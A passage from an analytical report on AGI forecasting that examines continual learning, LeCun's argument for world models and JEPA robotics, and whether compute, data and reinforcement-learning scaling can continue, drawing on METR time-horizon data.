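| StarCraft II practice | 60,000 years | 23 years at most | Over 2,500 |
| Text | 15.1 trillion tokens (K2-Horizon) | 3.5 billion tokens at most | Over 4,000 |
| Computation | Under 10²⁶ operations | Perhaps 3 × 10²³ | Under about 330 |

None of these comparisons is quite fair, because K2-Horizon learned dozens of subjects and languages from its text, and people start with brains shaped by evolution. Still, the table suggests that a brain does more computation for each word than AI training does. If so, developers may be able to get more out of scarce data by doing more computation on each example, for instance by having a model work out the implications of a document and then training it on both.

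The deficit also applies mainly to training. Within a single session, models can learn very efficiently, as GPT-6 Astra did when it solved most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person. But Astra does worse at a game that takes months to master. Mantell and Stewart report that it wins 35% of games at the highest difficulty of *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy game launched in 2026, while top human players, who have had time to practise, win about 95%. An employee learns quickly and retains what they learn, whereas LLMs don't retain what they learn in a session and learn slowly in training.

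### Byrnes's argument against learning by imitation

Perhaps the fast kind of learning could do the whole job, given a long enough context. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that it could not. His argument runs as follows:

1. A program learns the video game *Breakout* by reinforcement learning. It starts from nothing and improves over a million rounds, changing its weights as it goes.
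2. An LLM-style transformer watches all of this and learns to predict what the program will do next.
3. Its developers freeze its weights and ask it to carry on as the program would.
4. To do that, it would have to reproduce with fixed weights everything that further changes of weights would have done to the program. But a transformer passes its input through a limited number of layers, which is far too few for a long series of learning steps that build on one another.
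5. People also learn over weeks and months by changing the connections in their brains. A model trained to imitate their writing can therefore pick up what they know, but not their ability to keep learning.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for copying anyone, so one could reply that current methods already go beyond imitation. Byrnes accepts that his argument does not settle how much today's leading models owe to imitation. But the reply answers only part of his argument, because reinforcement learning also ends before deployment, and the number of layers is the same however the model was trained. One commenter pointed out that the fourth step is an objection to transformers with frozen weights, not to imitation.

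Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make better use of its own writing. Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more steps than the network has layers. Some designs may relax the limit on steps directly. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, described GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which usually means that a network sends data through some of its layers more than once.

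Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that writing notes does not solve the problem. Suppose developers remove everything related to linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices, and it would have to work this out afresh for every token it wrote. Its own notes would be as baffling as the textbooks. A student would also find the textbooks baffling at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could understand them.

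Another commenter replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. This might be very inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. Nobody has tested either prediction.

The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether a model can learn how to learn by imitation. A commenter cited a paper in which one system was trained to imitate another as it learned, and then seemed to improve faster than its teacher. Byrnes asked whether the imitator had ever outperformed the best play in its training data, since otherwise it might just have copied the winning strategy. The commenter agreed that the published graph did not show that it had. Researchers could settle this by cutting off the training data before the teacher finishes improving, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving by itself.

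Even if Byrnes is right, his argument matters less for most jobs than for fundamental research. In her first six months at a company, a new employee rarely has to learn anything like linear algebra from nothing. Most of what she learns is facts, preferences and habits that both she and an LLM could describe using concepts they already have. Byrnes says that models also struggle with large private codebases, which have many interlocking parts that appear nowhere on the internet. Learning such a codebase probably falls somewhere between learning those everyday facts and learning a new field from nothing.

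He also accepts that a program that gathered an LLM's experiences and repeatedly retrained its weights on them might work, but says the learning would then come from that program rather than from imitation. For a forecaster, it makes no difference which part of the system does the learning.

### What research had achieved by the end of 2026

Several groups have built systems that change their weights as they run. Titans, which Google researchers published at the end of 2024, has a memory that updates its weights as the model reads, making larger changes when the input is unexpected. After extra training, it correctly answered more than 90% of questions whose relevant facts were scattered across a million tokens of text. The largest version had 760 million parameters, about 1/500 of the 375 billion in the largest K2-Horizon model.

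The same researchers then developed Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly to help it retain new knowledge. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how they added part of this design to an existing model with 8 billion parameters, then had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned only from its context lost the first language when it learned the second. The altered model, whose memory updated at three speeds, did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

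In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to turn a document into a small set of additional weights, without a separate round of training for each document. Byrnes thought it clever but did not count it as real continual learning, presumably because knowing what a document says is different from building on it.

Dario Amodei's forecast that continual learning would be addressed in 2026 has come true only in a weak sense. Models got much better at managing notes and long histories, which accounted for a good part of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. But no leading company seems to have released a model that keeps changing its weights as it works for a customer. Amodei may not see that as a failure. He and Patel discussed whether continual learning is necessary in a February 2026 interview, and he said elsewhere that month that he doubted that it was.

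In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level continual learning was perhaps another 5 to 10 years away. Earlier in 2025, he had given even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

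### A missing idea or an expensive one?

Greenblatt thinks the difference between human and machine learning is one of degree. People mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses were already shrinking in 2025. Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, so they still have trouble judging their own work.

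Kokotajlo adds that an individual copy of a model may not need to learn efficiently. Replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he imagined tens of thousands of copies that collect experience, identify which skills they lack, build training tasks for those skills and update their shared weights. Together they might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a job sooner. This would work for accountancy, which thousands of copies can practise at once, but Kokotajlo acknowledges that it would not work for winning a war. It would also do little for the biologist whose slides are unlike anyone else's.

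*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether notes, retrieval and regular retraining are enough together. If they are, the main obstacles are the cost and difficulty of updating large models often, and both should shrink as smaller models become more capable. If they are not, AI may need to give up the sharp division between what a model holds in its context and what it stores in its weights, a division that brains do not have. Hope is an early attempt at this.

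Ordinary benchmarks can't tell these apart, because they measure what a model can do on one occasion. Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, has argued for measuring how much agents learn. An experiment could help: Epoch or another employer could give the same job to several new hires and two versions of one AI system for six months, with the same feedback for all of them. Both versions would keep notes, and one would also have its weights updated every night, whatever the cost. Each week everyone would get similar new tasks, along with a few unrelated ones to detect forgetting.

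If the version with nightly updates improved about as fast as the people, closing the gap would take only engineering and money, and a forecaster could estimate how quickly the cost would fall. If it levelled off after a few weeks however much the experimenters spent, or kept improving only by getting worse at everything else, that would be good evidence that closing the gap needs a new idea. A poor result from the version that only keeps notes would not be good evidence of this, because the reason could be that nobody had yet paid for the updates.

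## Testing the claim that AI must learn from the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs learn from the wrong material, so his objection to them would stand even if they could learn on the job. He says text holds only a narrow, abstract part of human knowledge, and a model trained on it lacks a sound intuition for physics, causality and space. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports that in a November interview he defended this view with a calculation comparing an LLM with a small child.

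### The four-year-old's data

A typical LLM, LeCun says, trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text publicly available online. At about three bytes per token, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves have carried about 2 megabytes a second to her brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

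LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes. He explained the figure of 2 megabytes a second in a September keynote to computer-vision researchers, published as an edited transcript in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. Each eye sends signals out through about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second. A person would need about 400,000 years to read as much text as an LLM does. LeCun nevertheless concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

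The two totals are about equal, though, so the arithmetic does not show that LLMs are short of data. LeCun's argument works only if the child gets a better kind of data, and counting bytes cannot show that.

Bytes are also a poor measure of information, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. Ordinary video compression can shrink raw footage about a hundredfold without much visible loss, while text shrinks only severalfold. If the child's data shrank by a factor of 100 and the LLM's text by a factor of 5, the text would be more than ten times larger than the child's data. The true factor for vision is probably lower, because the retina has already compressed the signal from at least 60 million light-sensitive cells. But LeCun's alternative to LLMs discards most visual detail as unpredictable, which is another reason not to count all visual data as useful.

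People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes, yet they still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. This shows that a mind can develop without vision, but because blind people still have touch, hearing and bodies that move, it doesn't show that a mind can develop without any experience of the physical world.

LeCun could still be right that text alone is not enough. But GPT-6 Astra also trained on more than a million hours of video, partly as transcripts and captions, which is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. A child can also touch what she sees, but LeCun does not rely heavily on this difference. He said in the keynote that babies under three months can hardly affect their surroundings, and that infants learn much of what they know about objects by watching.

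LeCun has also helped measure how much text can teach about the visible world. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compares text models with an image model on a standard set of 1,024 captioned images. For each image and its caption, the paper takes the ten images that the image model treats as most similar to the image and the ten captions that a text model treats as most similar to the caption, then counts how many match. With the best LLM tested, which has 72 billion parameters, 15.4% matched. The figure was 18.4% for a text model with only 109 million parameters that had been trained to represent two descriptions of the same scene in the same way.

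The small model needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach the same level of agreement. This result supports LeCun's complaint that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn about the world. It also suggests that text contains more information about the visible world than LLMs have extracted, which weakens his case against text as a source of training data. However, neither score is high, and the comparison does not test whether a model can work out what happens when a cup falls.

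### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has an older argument, which he used in talks in 2023, that does not depend on what a model learned from. Each token that an LLM writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that the model goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and never recovers. The chance that a chain of *n* steps is right is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, the chance is 37% after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. On these assumptions, an LLM could almost never complete a long proof or program.

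The formula treats the steps as independent, so what happened earlier makes no difference to the chance of error now. It also treats every error as permanent. Neither holds for a system that checks its work, because finding an error changes what the system does next. Suppose that whenever the work contains an error, the system has a 20% chance at each step of finding and fixing it. If *r* stands for that chance, the probability that the work is sound levels off at

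*r* / (*r* + *e*) = 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 95%

and stays there however long the chain gets.

| Steps | Chance the work is sound if errors are permanent | Chance if each step has a 20% chance of fixing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Current systems correct themselves in roughly this way when they reread their reasoning, run their code or submit a proof to a checker. Without such correction, the long proofs of 2026 would have been nearly impossible. LeCun's argument still partly holds where a system cannot detect its own error, as when GPT-6 Astra reported its own faulty setup as a discovery. It also partly holds where a mistake cannot be undone, such as a robot breaking a plate.

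### How LeCun's alternative works

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design for learning a world model. He argues that predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, which the current frame does not show. A JEPA therefore predicts an abstract summary of what comes next.

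One neural network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another, the predictor, takes the current embedding and a proposed action and estimates the embedding of the next frame. Training shrinks the gap between the estimate and the real embedding. The gap would also vanish if the encoder gave every frame the same embedding, but such embeddings would be useless. To prevent this, developers add a rule that keeps the embeddings varied or use an encoder they have already trained.

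A robot can use such a model to plan. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a system that works like this:

1. A person supplies a picture of the finished task, and the encoder turns it into a goal embedding.
2. The planner proposes many short sequences of movements.
3. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead, using each estimate as the input for the next.
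4. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot starts on the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

The third step has the weakness LeCun sees in LLMs, because each estimate depends on the one before. Zholus and colleagues reduced this weakness by training the predictor on ten steps of its own output instead of two. Before this change, larger versions were often no better than smaller ones at steering a simulated arm around an obstacle. Afterwards, performance rose steadily with the computing power used in training.

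### What JEPA and AMI Labs have shown

Planning is much faster when a model doesn't have to generate pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, a robot version of Meta's V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels needs about four minutes. V-JEPA 2 also needs little robot data. According to another survey, *World Models* (2026), Meta trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, after which it could plan for real robot arms without practising the particular task. But a million hours is far more than any child has seen, so JEPAs do not yet learn like children either.

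*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called such planning results promising but limited, and that still seems fair. The largest version of RoboJEPA, with 8 billion parameters, grasped an object in 67% of attempts on a real arm, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it in the right place in 27%. Another robot model, π0.5, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on these tasks, but it received its goals as text rather than pictures, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

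RoboJEPA's prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as Zholus and colleagues trained it with more computing power, much as those of LLMs do. In simulation, no version trained with less than a certain amount of computation could push an object towards a target. Scaling therefore helps LeCun's own alternative too, although he often criticises the faith in it. Judging by the curve, however, the model was close to the limit of what its current data and training could achieve.

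RoboJEPA came from Meta after LeCun had left. His company, AMI Labs, has shown much less. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion but had about a dozen staff and no product. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

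The paper with Balestriero, which lists AMI Labs among its affiliations, is about representations, not robots. LeCun and researchers at New York University also worked on a world model that can adjust while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected (NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026)). That would address part of the continual-learning problem. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a JEPA can do the kind of reasoning LLMs already do, and AMI Labs has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it is close.

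### Robots in factories and simulations

Companies that did not follow LeCun's advice have also made progress in the physical world. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. In a proof of concept on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the job.

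The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed. If 96% is the success rate for single parts and the robot never detects a mistake, LeCun's formula applies, and all ten parts in a container would be right only 66% of the time. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the model had improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance on the real line.

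Results on other tasks were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Google's earlier model failed every attempt at both tasks.

General-purpose LLMs are harder for LeCun to explain, because they can now control robots by writing code. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the model had painted a very good copy.

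Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test. It put LLMs in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart.

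Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

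By late November, LLMs held the top two places in the robot-control index run by Playground, a company that evaluates robots, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also reports that the best LLM completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, and that each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground suspects that AI companies are now training LLMs specifically for robots, because the newest top-ranked LLMs control robots much better than their coding scores would predict. If so, these results are weaker evidence that general training alone is enough, but they still count as progress by current methods.

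### The driver, the cat and the dishwasher

LeCun uses examples to show how much AI still lacks. A teenager can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice, while developers of self-driving cars already have billions of hours of driving data. A house cat can reach the top of a tall cupboard by pushing off a wall and the furniture. He says engineers can build robots strong and agile enough to do this, but cannot make them clever enough to do it by themselves. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher on the first try.

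Test results support the dishwasher example. Artificial Analysis included the task in its simulation, and all the models it tested put a combined total of only five dishes in the rack over 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The driving example is less clear, because a 17-year-old has already spent about 100,000 waking hours seeing and moving. Her 20 hours of lessons are more like Astra's five practice attempts after training than like the training itself. With those five attempts, Astra learned some tasks perfectly and hardly learned others at all. Nothing in these tests resembles the cat's jump, which happens too fast for the slow, deliberate control that LLMs currently rely on.

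How much this matters for AGI depends on whether AGI includes physical skill. If AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, a robot's clumsiness matters only if lack of physical experience also makes a model worse at thinking. LeCun accepts that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, and their failures on Epoch AI's office tasks had little to do with how objects behave. The claim that AI must learn from the physical world therefore gives forecasters little reason to predict a later date for AGI that is limited to cognitive tasks.

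If AGI includes physical skill, today's systems clearly fall short, and the forecast date should be later. It is much less clear that they need a new idea to get there. Playground calculates that the best system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year if progress continues at its pace since September, but only about a quarter if progress returns to its two-year trend. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, so a forecaster should put substantial weight on the lower figure.

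Loading an unfamiliar dishwasher would be a good test of LeCun's case against LLMs. If an LLM learned to do it reliably on a real robot after a few attempts, his case would lose one of its best examples. If LLMs still failed in a few years while a JEPA succeeded with much less data, that would be good evidence that he was right about what models should learn to predict.

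## Testing the claim that scaling will run out

Even if current methods could in principle learn everything AGI needs, they might stop improving before they do. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from more computing power, and no company can keep multiplying its computing power for ever. Some critics think each increase already improves models too little. Others think developers will soon lack the money, chips, electricity or data for the next one.

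### What a tenfold increase buys

Pretraining improves with size in a remarkably regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. If *C* is the computing power used in training, a model's average prediction error *L* is roughly

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

*E* is the minimum error, since nobody could predict every next word perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants *A* and α by training a series of smaller models. Only the second term, the avoidable error, shrinks as computing power grows.

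The error on a single token is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. An average error of *L* therefore represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among *e*ᴸ equally likely tokens. Suppose the floor is 1.70, the avoidable error is 0.25 and α is 0.15, values close to those DeepMind researchers found for language models in 2022.

| Computing power | Avoidable error | Total error | Equally likely tokens |
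|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| 10 times more | 0.18 | 1.88 | 6.5 |
| 100 times more | 0.13 | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 times more | 0.09 | 1.79 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.70 | 5.5 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the remaining avoidable error. If the first model cost $100 million to train, the one with 1,000 times the computing power would cost $100 billion at the same prices. The critics are therefore right that returns are diminishing, but returns were diminishing in this sense the whole time LLMs were progressing from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures.

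Both can be true because the error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any ability that people care about. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the error by about 0.07. That drop could come from the model getting slightly better at predicting every token. It could also come from the model learning to multiply, if one token in every hundred went from a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 to near certainty while the rest stayed the same. Developers can therefore use a scaling law to predict that their next model will have a lower error, but not whether it will be able to run a project.

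### How long the inputs can keep growing

In August 2024, when the computing power of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined what might stop that growth. The Decoder reported its finding that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations could be feasible by 2030, which would surpass GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 surpassed GPT-2. Such a run would be at least 2,000 times larger than those that produced most of the Claude models of 2026. The constants in the table imply that it would remove about two thirds of those models' avoidable error.

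Chips may not keep up with that pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the supply would grow about 39-fold in four years, while the largest training run, growing fourfold a year, would grow 256-fold. That run would need six or seven times its current share of the world's chips, or would have to last much longer. Some suppliers are growing faster. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

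Electricity is harder to expand quickly. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI had estimated the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts, which companies split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users.

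Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of xAI's Colossus, which draws about 0.3 gigawatts and took 122 days to build. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years and should be ready in late 2029 or 2030. A company must therefore either wait to learn what its last data centre achieved before ordering the next one, or risk far more money at once. This is a good reason to expect a gradual slowdown in scaling, but not a sudden stop.

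A loss of investor confidence could stop scaling suddenly, because investor sentiment can change much faster than the supply of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It still concludes that growth in computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. Companies may choose not to pursue that growth, even if it is feasible.

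Human-written text is the input closest to running out. To use extra computing power efficiently, developers enlarge the model and its training data at about the same rate, so a training run with 2,000 times more computing power needs about 45 times more data. Yann LeCun says a typical LLM is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and 45 times that is at least 900 trillion. That is more than the entire stock of human-written text, which researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Developers already supplement it with synthetic text, images and video, and with practice through reinforcement learning.

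### The price of reinforcement learning

Practice, or reinforcement learning, is a substitute that takes a lot of compute. Ord estimated how much in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), using OpenAI's published graphs of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Letting o1 reason for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while training it with 100 times more reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. Results for o3, OpenAI's next model, roughly followed the same trend.

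Multiplying the computing power for reinforcement learning by *R* generally gave about the same gain as multiplying reasoning time by √*R*. Ord then used earlier estimates of how reasoning time compares with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more computing power for pretraining. Matching the gain from one such step would take about 1,000 times more reasoning time, or about 1,000,000 (1,000²) times more computing power for reinforcement learning.

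Early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that the two stages were already equal for its Grok 4 model. Ord calculated that another million-fold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further progress by this route became expensive. Companies could still let their models reason for longer, but they would have to pay for the extra computation on every task.

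This fits Greenblatt's (2025) observation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning that year, yet progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

But Ord's slopes come from a few OpenAI models, and he notes that other companies treat such data as confidential. Developers also do not have to scale up the method of 2025. A method that learned more from each attempt would need less compute for the same gain, and every leading company has a strong reason to look for one. Better chips will lower the price of reasoning for longer, too.

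No slowdown was visible a year after Ord's calculation. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, without strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ord had also left room for further gains, and the companies do not say how much reinforcement learning they now use. His limit may be real but further off than he expected.

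### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the most cited evidence that progress has not slowed. Ziegler, Barnes and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed.
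2. It runs an AI agent on every task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly this form:

Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, so the horizon is not how long an AI can work alone.

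In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, which is about five doublings in the twenty months since March 2025.

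A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most jobs. Ziegler and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. If the same ratio holds now, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is 80% reliable on tasks of about five hours, and the formula implies that it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks, so the eight-minute estimate is only as accurate as the formula.

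The speed of the trend is better established than the horizons themselves. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November tasks also rely mostly on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

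Single measurements can therefore mislead even specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the best figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

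### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

METR takes most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions, and a program can usually grade the result. METR times people who are new to the task, as a new hire would be, so someone who knew the project might finish a two-hour task much faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in work whose results are harder to check.

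METR's November update included some work of that kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at designing evaluations, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

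In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its own researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

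The gap is wider if the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used company data to estimate 80% horizons, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Critics have objected that the index used for the extrapolation may be a poor guide, that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both.

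Even a 33-fold gap would not necessarily mean a long wait, because it is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at METR's current rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons at different levels, which suggests that messy work might be following the same trend with a delay. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, ordinary work will fall further behind. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle whether the gap is a fixed delay or a growing one, and the answer matters more for AGI than whether METR's headline figure doubles again.

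### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

People often respond to graphs like METR's by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Scott Alexander accepts this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). An epidemic, for example, slows when few people are left to infect. But he argues that forecasters tend to expect the flattening right away. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would flatten. The next model released scored well above their prediction.

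The Wharton team tried to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part, which is close to impossible. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is the original rate multiplied by 1 − *h*/*H*, where *h* is the current horizon and *H* is the ceiling. At a horizon of 27 hours, growth would have slowed by about 3% if the ceiling were 1,000 hours, and by about 0.3% if it were 10,000. The data are too noisy to tell these apart, yet at the current doubling time the second curve bends a year later and levels off ten times higher. METR declines to fit an S-curve for this reason. The saying is right about the shape of the curve, but it can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

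The same arithmetic should worry optimists, because a trend can show no sign of slowing until shortly before it ends. The airspeed record, another of Alexander's examples, rose for decades and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster kind of engine. Alexander also took his failed forecasts from people who predicted a slowdown too early. Gary Marcus's 2022 claim of a "wall" would fit that list, but someone could make an equally persuasive list of trends that stopped just after people began to rely on them.

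The airspeed record rose for so long because engineers replaced each type of engine when it reached its limit. Similarly, if the AI trend continues because researchers keep finding additions like reasoning training, it will not show that today's methods are enough.

Alexander asks anyone who predicts that the trend will slow to explain why, using estimates of data-centre growth and better algorithms. He thinks someone without such a model should use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. The input estimates above give a reason to expect slower growth from around 2030, and financial limits or regulation could slow it sooner.

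### Reaching AGI, stalling or falling short

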